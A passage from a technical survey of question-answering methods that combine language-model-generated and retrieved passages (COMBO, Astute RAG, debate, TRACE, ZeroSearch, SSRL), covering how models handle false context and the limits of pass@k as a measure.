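Across the three datasets, γ was 0.019, or about two percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.046. The analysis had at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.034 or more, so a smaller effect remains possible. The shared preference was much larger. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, while people chose them 36% of the time.

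Tan and colleagues' results did show an extra preference for a model's own text. Żatuchin calculated a γ of 0.148 from their DiffGR scores, with a p-value of 0.042, the lowest possible when comparing four models. But models from the same family favoured each other's passages almost as much as their own. A model's own passage also tends to repeat what the model already believes, whereas a model-written product description is based on the same facts as the human-written one it competes with. The larger effect may therefore come from shared beliefs rather than from a model recognising its own style. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands and discloses this as a competing interest, but the analysis uses public data. It covers no models released after 2024.

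### Evidence from newer models

Later studies have tested related questions without repeating Tan and colleagues' design. In *When to Trust Context*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) changed the answers in real passages, for example by moving a census from 2006 to 1966, and gave the altered passages to models. The models had seen a few example questions but no warning that a passage might be wrong. The last column shows how many of the questions with altered passages each model could answer from memory.

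| Model | Correct with the original passage | Correct with the altered passage | Correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.3 | 9.0 | 31.7 |
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 99.7 | 16.3 | 48.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 98.7 | 43.0 | 47.7 |

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7 resisted the false passages on most of the questions they could answer themselves. The smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 knew almost as much but usually followed the passage. Models accepted the altered passage more than 70% of the time when they could rarely or never recall the fact in 32 attempts, even if the change was as implausible as a census in 2106. This is a problem for generated passages too, because generators make most of their mistakes on facts they don't know well.

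*PHRBench* (2026) tests how well models reason after reading a false statement. It pairs 460 questions on science and coding with background text that is either true or contains one falsehood, and the text never gives away the answer. Across 18 models, accuracy was on average 7.7 points lower with the false text than with the true text. GPT-5.2 had the largest drop, from 61.6% to 44.7%, while Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 57.5% to 48.4%. The main comparison has no condition without background text, so some of the difference may come from losing the help of the true text. GPT-5.2 also had more correct answers to lose, and its relative drop of 27% was about the same as that of Mistral 7B, which fell from 21.1% to 15.7%.

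The position of a passage also matters. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* that seven models handled contradictions between pieces of evidence poorly and tended to favour whichever piece came earlier.

How a false statement reaches the model may matter just as much. *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) asked Claude Opus 5 for the colour code of an invented item. The model could not know the code from training, and it could decline to answer. When a false code appeared only in an earlier statement attributed to Opus 5 itself, the model adopted the code in none of 24 trials. When the code came from a tool's record, the model adopted it in 7 of 24 trials, though an identical test four days earlier had given 14 of 24. When the prompt announced two records in advance and told the model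 to inspect both, Opus 5 adopted the false code from ordinary text in all 60 trials.

The last result is the most relevant because a generate-then-read prompt also presents its passage as material for the task. But the experiment used only one artificial task, and accepting the code was not unreasonable, since nothing in the prompt contradicted it. In a separate run where Opus 5 could check the code with a reliable lookup tool, it used the tool in all 144 conversations and gave the correct code every time.

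## Combining generated and retrieved passages (2023–2026)

GenRead's trained reader scored higher with generated and retrieved passages together than with either kind alone. However, when the two kinds contradict each other, readers often base their answers on the generated passage, even if it is false. Later methods try to keep the extra correct answers that come from generated passages while reducing the errors. They differ mainly in how they distinguish false passages from true ones.

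### Generator-Retriever-Generator

The simplest of these methods doesn't look for false passages at all. Abdallah and Jatowt (2024), in *Generator-Retriever-Generator Approach for Open-Domain Question Answering*, give both kinds of passage to a second, fairly large language model:

1. InstructGPT writes 10 to 50 passages for the question. An encoder compares each one with the question, and the system keeps the two or five most similar.
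2. A dense retriever named EMDR finds passages in Wikipedia.
3. A LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, fine-tuned for the task, reads both sets and answers.

With five generated passages, the system's exact match (EM) score was 58.5 on NQ, 76.8 on TriviaQA and 56.0 on WebQ. It beat GenRead's merged passages by 4.5 points on NQ and 2.5 on TriviaQA but was no better on WebQ, even though its reader was more than twice the size of GenRead's.

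The same LLaMA reader scored 44.5 on NQ with generated passages alone and 42.6 with retrieved passages alone. These scores make the benefit of combining them look larger than it probably is. The retrieved-only test used DPR, while the combined system used EMDR, a better retriever. The original EMDR system had already scored 52.5 on NQ. The score of 42.6 is also suspiciously low, since a FiD reader with a ninth of the parameters scored 46.7 with ten DPR passages.

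Choosing the generated passages most similar to the question does not filter out false ones. It may make the problem worse, because Tan and colleagues found that readers favour generated passages that resemble the question.

### COMBO: pairing passages that agree

Training a reader on both sources does not fully solve conflicts between them. In *Merging Generated and Retrieved Knowledge for Open-Domain QA*, Zhang, Khalifa and colleagues (2023) found that adding generated passages turned 16% of a FiD reader's correct answers into wrong ones on NQ questions where the two sources often disagreed. Their method, COMBO, pairs each generated passage with a retrieved one and places the pairs most likely to support the right answer first.

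Combining generated and retrieved passages relies on the assumptions that retrieved passages are true, though they may be irrelevant, and that generated passages are relevant, though they may be false. If a passage of each kind supports the same answer, the retrieved one must be relevant and the generated one is probably true, so the answer is likely to be correct.

To check the second assumption, the researchers read 100 generated passages for NQ questions. They found a plausible answer in 94 of them, but it was wrong in 48. One passage named Walter Brennen as the actor who played Floyd on *The Andy Griffith Show*, when it was Howard McNear. They did not check the first assumption, which they describe as commonly made for text from Wikipedia.

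COMBO scores a generated passage g and a retrieved passage r by the probability that both support the correct answer:

P(g and r support it) = P(r supports it) · P(g supports it | r supports it)

Two small classifiers estimate the factors on the right. Training them takes labelled pairs, which no dataset had, so the researchers derived labels from the behaviour of a FiD reader trained on retrieved passages. For each pair, they gave the reader four different inputs and checked its answers:

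| Input to the reader | Answer if the pair is consistent | Answer if the pair conflicts |
|---|---|---|
| All ten retrieved passages | Right | Right |
| The same without r | Wrong | Wrong |
| All ten plus g | Right | Wrong |
| All ten with g in place of r | Right | Wrong |

In both cases, the reader needs r to answer correctly. In a consistent pair, g can take the place of r, while in a conflicting pair, g misleads the reader even when r is present. These labels are called silver because they are produced automatically and are less reliable than human labels. The researchers checked 150 of the classifiers' judgments by hand and found that 78% were correct.

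With ten passages of each kind, there are 100 possible pairs. A pair scores zero if the first classifier gives r a probability of 50% or less. An algorithm picks the ten pairs with the highest total score, using each passage once. A FiD reader then encodes the two passages of each pair together, with the generated one first. COMBO keeps every passage, so false ones still reach the reader, but they are paired with retrieved text and usually come lower in the order.

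The table gives EM for a reader with 770 million parameters.

| Passages | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved only | 46.7 | 61.9 | 48.1 | 59.9 |
| Generated only | 40.3 | 67.8 | 51.5 | 42.6 |
| Both, unpaired | 52.7 | 74.2 | 51.1 | 61.6 |
| Both, paired at random | 53.3 | 74.2 | 51.6 | 61.5 |
| Both, paired by COMBO | 54.2 | 74.6 | 53.0 | 61.6 |

Most of the improvement over a single source comes from using both. COMBO adds an average of 1.3 points on the first three datasets, of which about 0.4 comes from pairing passages, even at random. Better matching could not add much more. Pairing passages using the accepted answers, which a real system could not do, raised the NQ score only to 55.6.

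COMBO helped most where conflicts were most frequent. In one group of NQ questions, more than half of the possible pairs combined a retrieved passage containing the answer with a generated one lacking it. On these questions, the reader scored 61.8 with retrieved passages alone, 56.6 with both kinds unpaired and 61.0 with COMBO. COMBO therefore recovered most of the loss caused by adding generated passages, but the reader still did slightly better without them. The group contains only 1.6% of the questions, or about 140, so COMBO's gain of 4.4 points is about six more correct answers.

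COMBO made no difference overall on HotpotQA. About a quarter of the dataset's questions are comparisons, which can be answered correctly even from a false passage. One question was whether Keith Bostic or Jerry Glanville is younger. ChatGPT gave the wrong birth date for Bostic, but that date still correctly made him the younger of the two.

### When both passages repeat the same mistake

Agreement is strong evidence only if the two sources rarely make the same mistake. Let r and g now stand for the probabilities that the retrieved and the generated passage give the right answer, and let c be the probability that they name the same wrong answer when both are wrong. If one passage being right doesn't make the other more likely to be right, the probability that an answer they agree on is correct is

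r·g / (r·g + (1 − r)(1 − g)·c)

Suppose r is 0.7 and g is 0.5, which is close to the share of correct generated passages in the sample of 100. If the two passages rarely share a mistake, with c at 0.1, an answer they agree on is right 96% of the time. With c at 0.5, this falls to 82%. If wrong passages always name the same wrong answer, the figure drops to 70%, the same as for the retrieved passage alone.

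Generated and retrieved passages are likely to share mistakes because the generator learned from much of the same text that the retriever searches. A popular misconception can appear in both, and a language model may also have written the retrieved page. COMBO's first assumption, that everything retrieved is true, rules out such cases. This assumption is more reasonable for a fixed copy of Wikipedia than for the open web.

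### Astute RAG

In October 2024, Wang, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *ASTUTE RAG*, dropped the assumption that retrieved text is true. RAG stands for retrieval-augmented generation, the usual name for giving retrieved text to a language model. Their method needs no training and works with models available only through an online interface. One model does everything:

1. **Write.** The model writes passages from memory, up to a set limit. The prompt asks for accurate information and tells it to write "I don't know" if it is unsure.
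2. **Label.** The system combines these with the retrieved passages and marks each as coming from memory or from outside.
3. **Group.** The model merges passages that agree into one summary, puts conflicting claims in separate summaries and drops irrelevant text. Each summary lists its sources.
4. **Choose.** The model proposes an answer from each summary, gives it a confidence score and selects the best-supported answer.

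A single prompt can cover steps 3 and 4, so the method needs only two calls to the model. The grouping can also run several times before the final choice.

A finished passage doesn't show whether the model was unsure of its contents. The first step partly addresses this problem by letting the model decline to write one. When limited to one passage per question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an average of 0.69, so it declined for nearly a third of the questions.

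In one of the paper's examples, the model was asked who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks* and wrongly wrote that it was Zachary Levi. One retrieved passage also connected Levi with the role, but four others named Jason Lee, the correct answer. The model gave Lee a confidence of 95% and Levi 25%. A rule that accepted any answer found in both the model's memory and a retrieved passage would have accepted Levi as well.

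The main test used 1,042 questions from NQ, TriviaQA, PopQA and BioASQ, a biomedical dataset. Each question came with ten passages from Google, and about 70% of these passages did not contain the answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each model answered correctly.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large | Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passages | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
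| Retrieved passages | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Retrieved and generated | 53.6 | 54.7 | 52.7 | 48.7 |
| Best competing method | 58.8 | 57.6 | 59.5 | 51.2 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Simply adding generated passages to the prompt lowered the scores of two models and barely helped the others. GenRead's merged passages had brought much larger gains, but its reader was trained to use them.

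Astute RAG scored highest with all four models, though with the two Mistral models it beat the best competitor by only a few questions. With Claude, either memory alone or retrieval alone, but not both, gave the right answer on 19.2% of questions. Memory was right in 47.4% of these cases and retrieval in 52.6%, so always trusting the same source would have been right only about half the time. Astute RAG chose the right answer in about 80% of these cases.

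Further tests with Gemini suggest that the grouping and source labels matter less than the paper implies. Having the model filter out irrelevant passages, both generated and retrieved, raised the score from 53.7 to 57.9. Grouping the passages without source labels raised it to 58.6, and adding the labels raised it to 59.2. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from having a generated passage and removing irrelevant text.

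Wang, Wan and colleagues also tested a worst case, in which Claude received five passages per question and none was helpful. With ordinary retrieval, its accuracy was more than 50 points lower than with no passages. Astute RAG brought it back close to the level without passages, while the other retrieval methods stayed far below. This is a strength, but the test favours methods that use the model's memory, because Claude could already answer many of the questions and only had to avoid being distracted. The test does not show whether the method can reject a false generated passage.

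The model that wrote the passage also produces the confidence scores, so they are not independent evidence either. Another language model judged that 95% of the scores matched the text they were based on, but a score can match the text even when the text is wrong.

### Ambiguous questions and false documents

Astute RAG looks for one best answer, but some questions have several. Someone who asks when Michael Jordan was born could mean the basketball player (1963) or the computer scientist (1956). *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a benchmark that mixes such questions with false and irrelevant documents. It has 500 questions, with an average of 2.2 correct answers and 5.5 documents each. The researchers made the false documents by replacing the correct answer in a real text, such as changing the basketball player's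 birth year to 1998. A response counts as correct only if it includes every correct answer and no false one.

They also proposed a competing method, MADAM-RAG, which uses a debate between copies of one language model and writes no background passage:

1. Each copy reads a single document and answers from it, with an explanation.
2. Another copy, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary that can include several of them.
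3. The first copies read the summary and may revise their answers. The debate ends when none of them changes its answer, or after three rounds.

Reading each document separately keeps a correct answer from getting lost among the others when only one document supports it. The table compares the two methods with putting all documents in one prompt. FaithEval tests whether a model resists false documents, and AmbigDocs tests how it handles ambiguous questions.

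| Model | Method | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | One prompt | 27.3 | 54.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Astute RAG | 37.1 | 46.8 | 31.8 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Debate | 43.1 | 58.2 | 34.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | One prompt | 38.5 | 41.2 | 20.6 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Astute RAG | 44.6 | 39.8 | 20.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Debate | 57.7 | 52.7 | 26.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | One prompt | 21.0 | 51.5 | 25.0 |
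| GPT-4o mini | Astute RAG | 34.0 | 15.0 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Debate | 38.5 | 63.0 | 28.0 |

Astute RAG resisted false documents better than the single prompt did, but it did worse on ambiguous questions with all three models. The researchers had changed its last step to ask for all correct answers, so the original instruction to choose one answer cannot fully explain the worse results. Its generated passage may be part of the problem, since models answering from memory usually gave only one answer and scored at most 4.3 on AmbigDocs.

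The debate scored highest in every test, but on RAMDocs its lead over the single prompt with Llama was only 1.8 points, or nine questions. It can also take many more calls to the model, about 20 with five or six documents and three rounds, compared with two for Astute RAG. On FaithEval, one round was enough for Llama to reach 37.8, slightly above Astute RAG, and the other two rounds added 5.3 points.

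No method performed well when false documents outnumbered true ones. In a separate test, the researchers took questions with two correct answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. Accuracy fell by 46% with both the single prompt and Astute RAG. The debate remained the most accurate method, but its accuracy also fell.

These benchmarks use artificial falsehoods, and success on them may not carry over to ordinary text. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) describes a related system for conflicts between Chinese and English documents. The system extracts an answer from each document, then groups the answers using fixed rules. It did better than a single model call on the original benchmark, but the documents were so regular that a simple set of extraction rules scored perfectly. When the text was made more natural, the system did worse than the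 single call.

### TRACE: training the reader to choose

Prompts and debates add work to every question. A method from September 2026 moves that work into training. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, fine-tuned readers to judge for themselves when to use the context they receive and when to rely on memory. Their method, TRACE, prepares the training data in three steps:

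1. The reader answers a question from memory.
2. It then answers with retrieved context, in a debate of up to five rounds. A stronger model criticises its answers, and a third model decides when to stop.
3. The system compares all these answers with the known correct one. It records whether memory, the context or both supported the correct answer, and drops the question if neither did.

The debate also supplies wrong answers that the reader found tempting. Training makes the correct answer y⁺ more probable and a wrong one y⁻ less so. Without the weights for different types of example, the loss is

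loss = −(1/T⁺) · Σ_t log p(y_t⁺) − λ · (1/T⁻) · Σ_t log(1 − p(y_t⁻))

where T⁺ and T⁻ are the answers' lengths in tokens and λ sets the importance of avoiding the wrong one. Models trained this way sometimes stopped too early, answering "First" for "First Lady of the United States", for example. Huang and colleagues therefore added a term that gives later tokens more weight and penalises ending an answer too soon.

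After training, the reader draws on its parametric knowledge while reading the context, so it needs no debate or generated passage. The table shows exact match (EM) on single-fact questions with true or false context, and on a separate set of questions whose context contradicts itself. Knowledgeable-R1, an earlier method, uses reinforcement learning to strengthen a model's use of its parametric knowledge.

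| Method | Qwen2.5 7B, true | Qwen2.5 7B, false | Qwen2.5 7B, contradictory | Llama 3.1 8B, true | Llama 3.1 8B, false | Llama 3.1 8B, contradictory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No context | 31.7 | 32.3 | 29.7 | 39.9 | 42.7 | 32.1 |
| Context in the prompt | 74.4 | 11.3 | 59.5 | 76.4 | 24.9 | 61.2 |
| Astute RAG | 77.6 | 10.3 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 17.3 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.7 | 22.0 | 68.5 | 73.8 | 35.9 | 70.1 |
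| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9 | 29.4 | 76.3 | 80.0 | 44.6 | 73.7 |
| TRACE | 86.9 | 37.5 | 90.6 | 91.9 | 44.9 | 92.6 |

Astute RAG did much worse here than in its own worst-case test. With false context, it scored far below the same models without any context. The context here stated a wrong answer, while the passages in the earlier test were only unhelpful. The models were also much smaller than Claude, and Wang, Wan and colleagues had warned that weaker models might not follow their instructions well. In another test in the same paper, Llama scored 1.7 on HotpotQA with Astute RAG and 24.4 with the context in an ordinary prompt. That gap looks more like a formatting failure than a lack of knowledge.

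TRACE made models better at both using true context and resisting false context, so it didn't simply teach them to distrust what they read. In one example, the models were asked for the native language of the head of government of Robert Evans's country and given a passage that wrongly described Evans as Belgian. Knowledgeable-R1 answered "Dutch", while the model trained with TRACE rejected the claim and answered "English".

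However, the debate, which the paper emphasizes, contributes less to the improvement than the term for complete answers. Across six tests with Qwen, removing the debate lowered the average score from 65.5 to 62.8, while removing the term lowered it to 61.4. Without the term, Qwen scored 32.1 on single-fact questions with false context, almost the same as with no context. Part of TRACE's advantage therefore comes from finishing answers, which raises EM scores, rather than from choosing the right source.

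The advantage also depended on the model and the task. With Llama and false context, TRACE led Knowledgeable-R1 by only 0.3 points on single-fact questions and trailed it by 5.2 on multi-step questions with one false step. It also trailed with both models on HotpotQA, which mixes useful passages with irrelevant ones and where the main difficulty is finding and connecting facts.

### What each method uses to detect a false passage

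| Method | Sign that a claim is false | Training needed |
|---|---|---|
| Generator-Retriever-Generator | None beyond what the reader learns | Reader |
| COMBO | A generated passage disagrees with a relevant retrieved one | Classifiers and reader |
| Astute RAG | Little support from other passages, a less reliable source or low stated confidence | None |
| Debate | The claim does not hold up against other documents | None |
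| TRACE | Patterns learned from questions with known answers | Reader |

The scores in these papers are not comparable because the readers, questions and measures differ. Only the first three methods use passages written from memory. The debate and TRACE results show how well a reader resists false text in general, but neither experiment used a language model's own mistakes.

Source labels seem to help more when a reader has learned what they mean. COMBO gives its trained reader each pair of passages in a fixed order, which shows which one was retrieved. Mixing up that order lowered EM on NQ by 1.5 points, more than removing any other part of the method. For Astute RAG's untrained reader, removing the labels lowered the score by only 0.6 points.

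Telling a system which source to trust is a poor substitute for training. *RAG-Stress* (2026) reports how often 15 systems replaced a correct answer from memory with a false one from a document. Strict instructions to follow the documents raised this rate by an average of 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points compared with softer instructions. The researchers found no clear evidence that the strict wording also corrected more of the systems' own mistakes.

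## Training models to write their own search results (2025)

In 2025, researchers began using generated passages to train search agents, which are language models that write their own queries, read the results and search again until they can answer. These agents are often trained with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and becomes more likely to repeat the kinds of attempts that earn a high reward. Each attempt can involve several searches, and commercial search engines charge for every one. A language model can write the search results instead, much as GenRead's generator wrote background passages.

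In *ZEROSEARCH*, Sun, Qiao and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of a training run with about 64,000 queries. Google results would cost $586.70 through a paid interface, while renting processors for a model that writes the results would cost $17.70 to $70.80, depending on the model's size. The saving depends heavily on the price of a search. In *SearchGym*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) put the cost of 720,000 searches at more than $500. If the total was close to $500, 64,000 searches would cost about $45, less than the $70.80 for the largest model.

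Another reason to avoid real search, besides cost, is that the quality of its results varies unpredictably, which Sun and colleagues say makes training unstable. *REDSearcher* (2026) built an offline search environment for early experiments, partly because it found external search interfaces unreliable.

### ZeroSearch

ZeroSearch trains an agent with a simulator, a language model that imitates Google:

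1. A language model answers questions with the real search engine. A model acting as judge labels each document from these searches "useful" if it contains enough information to answer the query, and "noisy" otherwise.
2. These examples teach the simulator, a Qwen2.5 model with 3, 7 or 14 billion parameters, to write five snippets of about 30 words for a query. The word "useful" or "noisy" in its prompt sets their quality.
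3. The agent practises on questions from NQ and HotpotQA, using the simulator's snippets. Its reward is the F1 score of its final answer.
4. After training, the agent uses Google.

The results get worse as training proceeds, so that the agent learns the basic procedure first and then learns to cope with poor documents. At step i of m, the probability of noisy results is

p_i = p_s + (p_e − p_s) · (b^(i/m) − 1) / (b − 1)

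where p_s and p_e are the starting and final probabilities and b is 4. For agents with 7 billion parameters, the probability rises from 0 to 0.75. It is only 0.25 at the halfway point, because most of the increase comes late.

The simulator's prompt contains the agent's question and the correct answer, so the snippets don't come purely from its memory. Sun and colleagues added these to extend what the simulator could write about. In one example, the prompt gave Tom Dumoulin as the runner-up in the 2018 Tour de France. The simulator's snippet put Dumoulin second but listed Geraint Thomas, who won the race, as third.

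Every ZeroSearch experiment includes the answer in the simulator's prompt, so the results are not evidence that parametric knowledge can replace a search engine. A simulator given the answer may also return it for a badly written query, which would teach the agent less about searching well.

False details matter less here than in GenRead because the agent is supposed to learn how to search, not the content of the snippets. Training also masks the snippets' tokens, leaving them out of the loss so that the agent isn't trained to reproduce them. Without masking, one agent's average score fell from 36.1 to 34.5.

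### Scores against training with real search

The main comparison was with Search-R1, an agent trained with real search. Both agents used Google when tested. The table shows average exact match (EM) over seven datasets. Unlike the "base" models, the "instruct" models had learned to follow instructions before this training.

| Agent | Search-R1 | ZeroSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 39.5 | 40.9 |
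| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, base | 32.8 | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5 3B, instruct | 28.1 | 31.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, base | 34.2 | 36.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, instruct | 30.5 | 31.0 |

ZeroSearch had the higher average with all six models, but its lead was less than two points with five of them. With the 7-billion-parameter base model, Search-R1 was ahead on three of the seven datasets. The results support the claim that simulated search can train an agent about as well as real search, but they are weak evidence that it is better.

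Training with a small, untuned simulator produced most of the gain that a larger, tuned one did. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 8.8 before training and 29.4 after training with a simulator of the same size that was prompted but not tuned. With a tuned 14-billion-parameter simulator, it scored 34.5. Most of the improvement probably came from learning the procedure, such as when to search and how to give a short answer.

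Gradually adding noise also seemed to help, since the same agent scored lower, at 32.6, when half the results were noisy throughout. However, the gradual version never went above 25% noise for this model, so the test can't separate the effect of the order from the effect of having far fewer noisy results.

### Self-search: the agent writes the results too

*SSRL* (self-search reinforcement learning; Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed the separate simulator. The agent writes its reasoning, a query, an "information" block containing the results, and the answer in one pass. It can repeat the query and information steps before answering. The agent isn't given the correct answer, so its results come entirely from parametric knowledge.

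In one of the paper's examples, a trained Llama model with 3 billion parameters was asked about the first Nobel Prize in Physics. It wrote the query "first Nobel Prize in Physics", then three results that all named Röntgen, and answered correctly. It also correctly answered a question about who plays the mouse in *Alice in Wonderland*, but in the results it wrote, it cited Wikipedia and IMDb as sources without having consulted either.

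During training, the model makes five attempts at each question. The reward depends mainly on the outcome, with a small part for following the required format:

| | Correct answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct format | 1 | 0.1 |
| Wrong format | 0.9 | 0 |

The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each reward r_i with those of the other attempts:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the five rewards) / (standard deviation of the five rewards)

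Training makes attempts with a positive A_i more likely and those with a negative A_i less likely. If one attempt earns 1 and four earn 0.1, the successful attempt has an A_i of 2 and each of the others has −0.5. If all five are wrong but correctly formatted, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from comparing them. Training can therefore make an occasional correct answer more frequent, but it cannot directly reinforce one that never appears.

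SSRL masks the tokens in the information block, even though the model wrote them, so the rewards directly change only how the model reasons, searches and answers. Masking improved accuracy for both Llama models tested. Fan and colleagues suggest that it keeps the model from copying the information and makes it reason more fully. But no part of the reward depends on whether the information is true, so a false block followed by a correct answer earns the full reward.

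### Results without and with real search

The table shows average EM for Llama models, using the better of the base and instruct versions where the paper tested both. In the second row, the model learned to reason through reinforcement learning but wrote no queries or information blocks.

| Method | Search when tested | 3B, six datasets | 3B, without Bamboogle | 8B, six datasets | 8B, without Bamboogle |
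|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | None | 20.7 | 20.5 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Reinforcement learning only | None | 26.5 | 27.6 | 38.6 | 36.9 |
| SSRL | None | 35.2 | 34.6 | 43.1 | 40.9 |
| Search-R1 | Google | 32.6 | 35.2 | 40.4 | 41.3 |
| ZeroSearch | Google | 34.0 | 37.8 | 41.5 | 41.8 |

SSRL's lead over the two agents with real search depends on its scores on Bamboogle, a small set of two-step questions. Without Bamboogle, both agents were ahead of SSRL at both model sizes. The methods also don't seem to have answered the same Bamboogle questions. SSRL's scores in the table are consistent with the full set of 125 questions, while those for Search-R1 and ZeroSearch are consistent with a set of 72.

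Coming close to agents that use Google is still impressive for a model with no search. However, reinforcement learning alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model from 25.0 to 38.6, and self-search added only another 4.5 points, compared with 8.7 for the smaller model.

SSRL also depends on how much the model knows. With Qwen2.5 7B it scored 30.2, well below Search-R1 (36.2) and ZeroSearch (37.7). Qwen models are usually better than Llama models at mathematics, so Fan and colleagues conclude that a model that reasons well doesn't necessarily know many facts.

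Because SSRL uses the same format as Search-R1, real results can replace the generated ones when the agent is in use. These are the average scores with different limits on the number of replacements:

| Model (instruct) | Self-search only | One real search | Up to three | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 35.2 | 40.0 | 41.9 | 41.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.1 | 41.6 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 26.0 | 29.8 | 32.8 | 33.0 |
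| Qwen2.5 7B | 30.2 | 38.0 | 47.9 | 46.8 |

Three of the four models improved, so an agent can learn much of how to search without using a search engine. Llama 3.1 8B got worse, possibly because real results differ from the text it had learned to write. It still needed search for obscure facts, scoring 7.0% from memory and 35.0% with real search on 200 questions from SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

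Fan and colleagues also tried searching only when needed. The agent always used real search for its first query, and for later queries only if its uncertainty was rising. This cut the number of searches by 20% to 42%, with little loss of accuracy except for Qwen2.5 7B, whose accuracy fell from 46.8 to 43.4. *AdaSearch* (2025) instead trains a model to state explicitly whether it needs to search.

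### One right answer in 1,024 attempts

Fan and colleagues first tested self-search on models that had not yet been trained for it, sampling up to 1,024 answers per question. On TriviaQA, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one correct answer for 81.2% of the questions, compared with 81.4% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Across six datasets, the smaller model's score rose from 25.5% with one attempt to 67.8% with 1,024. The researchers interpret this as a sign that models have substantial knowledge they rarely express.

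This measure, pass@k, counts a question as solved if any of k answers is correct. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An answer that appears once in 200 attempts on average therefore has a 99.4% chance of appearing at least once in 1,024, even if it is a lucky guess. A program that picked years at random from the last century would almost certainly produce the right one in that many attempts, but someone who didn't already know the answer would have no way to pick it out.

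Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, proposed a stricter measure, Cover@τ, the share of questions for which at least a proportion τ of the answers is correct. They proved that pass@k is a weighted average of this measure over all values of τ:

pass@k = ∫₀¹ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) · Cover@τ dτ

When k is 1,024, 99.4% of the weight falls on values of τ below 0.005. So pass@1,024 mostly measures whether the model can give a correct answer at all, and barely reflects how often it does. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, an ordinary model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends keeping k between 2 and 32 for similar reasons.

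The curve that Fan and colleagues fitted to their results has the same problem. It predicts the share of questions solved as

exp(a · k^b)

with a and b both negative. As k grows, k^b approaches zero and the share approaches 100%, as if every model knew every answer. At 1,024 attempts, the curve was already too high for all nine models in the paper's appendix.

Majority voting, which picks the most common answer across attempts, improved only slightly as the number of attempts grew. As with RECITE, a correct answer loses when a wrong one is more common, however many attempts there are.

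Fan and colleagues also trained models on the test questions without the correct answers, rewarding answers that matched the model's own majority answer. Llama 3.2 3B then averaged 56.1%, close to the 59.4% it had scored when a question counted as correct if any of 1,024 attempts was right. It's unclear how training on majority votes could raise the score this much when voting itself helped so little.

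Pass@k is especially misleading on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. With enough attempts, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B exceeded the 10% score of OpenAI's o1. But the small models got credit for a question if even one of hundreds of attempts was correct, while o1's score was ordinary accuracy. BrowseComp answers are easy to check once found, but checking them requires a search engine, which self-search was meant to replace.

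Newer models answer many more BrowseComp questions without tools. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports that MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% with only four attempts. This is much stronger evidence of usable knowledge, though some BrowseComp answers may have leaked into training data. On 335 new questions that depended on facts from the previous 90 days, every model scored below 2% without search. *EvoBrowseComp* (2026) also uses recent facts and reports scores below 11% without tools and below 50% with them.

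Models seem to store facts that they fail to express, but repeated sampling is a poor way to reach them. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to judge proposed answers from a model's internal activations. They measured knowledge by how often a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. On this measure, scoring answers with the classifier showed on average 40% more knowledge than scoring them with the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma 2 9B but only 14% for Llama 3 8B.

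For 56% of the roughly 1,700 questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers then added the correct answer to the list. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked it above every wrong answer, although the model had never produced it. Pass@k therefore misses some stored facts and counts correct guesses as knowledge. But recognising a supplied answer is easier than recalling it, so the model may not have been able to produce these facts itself.

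### Longer self-searches

Fan and colleagues tested two ways of using more tokens on each attempt. In multi-turn self-search, the model received a separate prompt to write results for each query, for up to ten rounds. In the other, the researchers added "Wait, wait, wait" after the answer to make the model reconsider. For the same number of tokens, both had a lower pass@k than many short, independent attempts. Pass@k favours short attempts because more of them fit within the same number of tokens, which gives the model more chances to be right.

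Extra rounds also bring in no new evidence, since all the text comes from the same weights. In one multi-turn example, the model had to decide whether the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood shared a nationality. It wrote that Derrickson, who is American, grew up in Canada, so it answered "no". In an example of reconsidering, the model already had the right answer, wrote a definition of "American" that added nothing, and repeated the answer.

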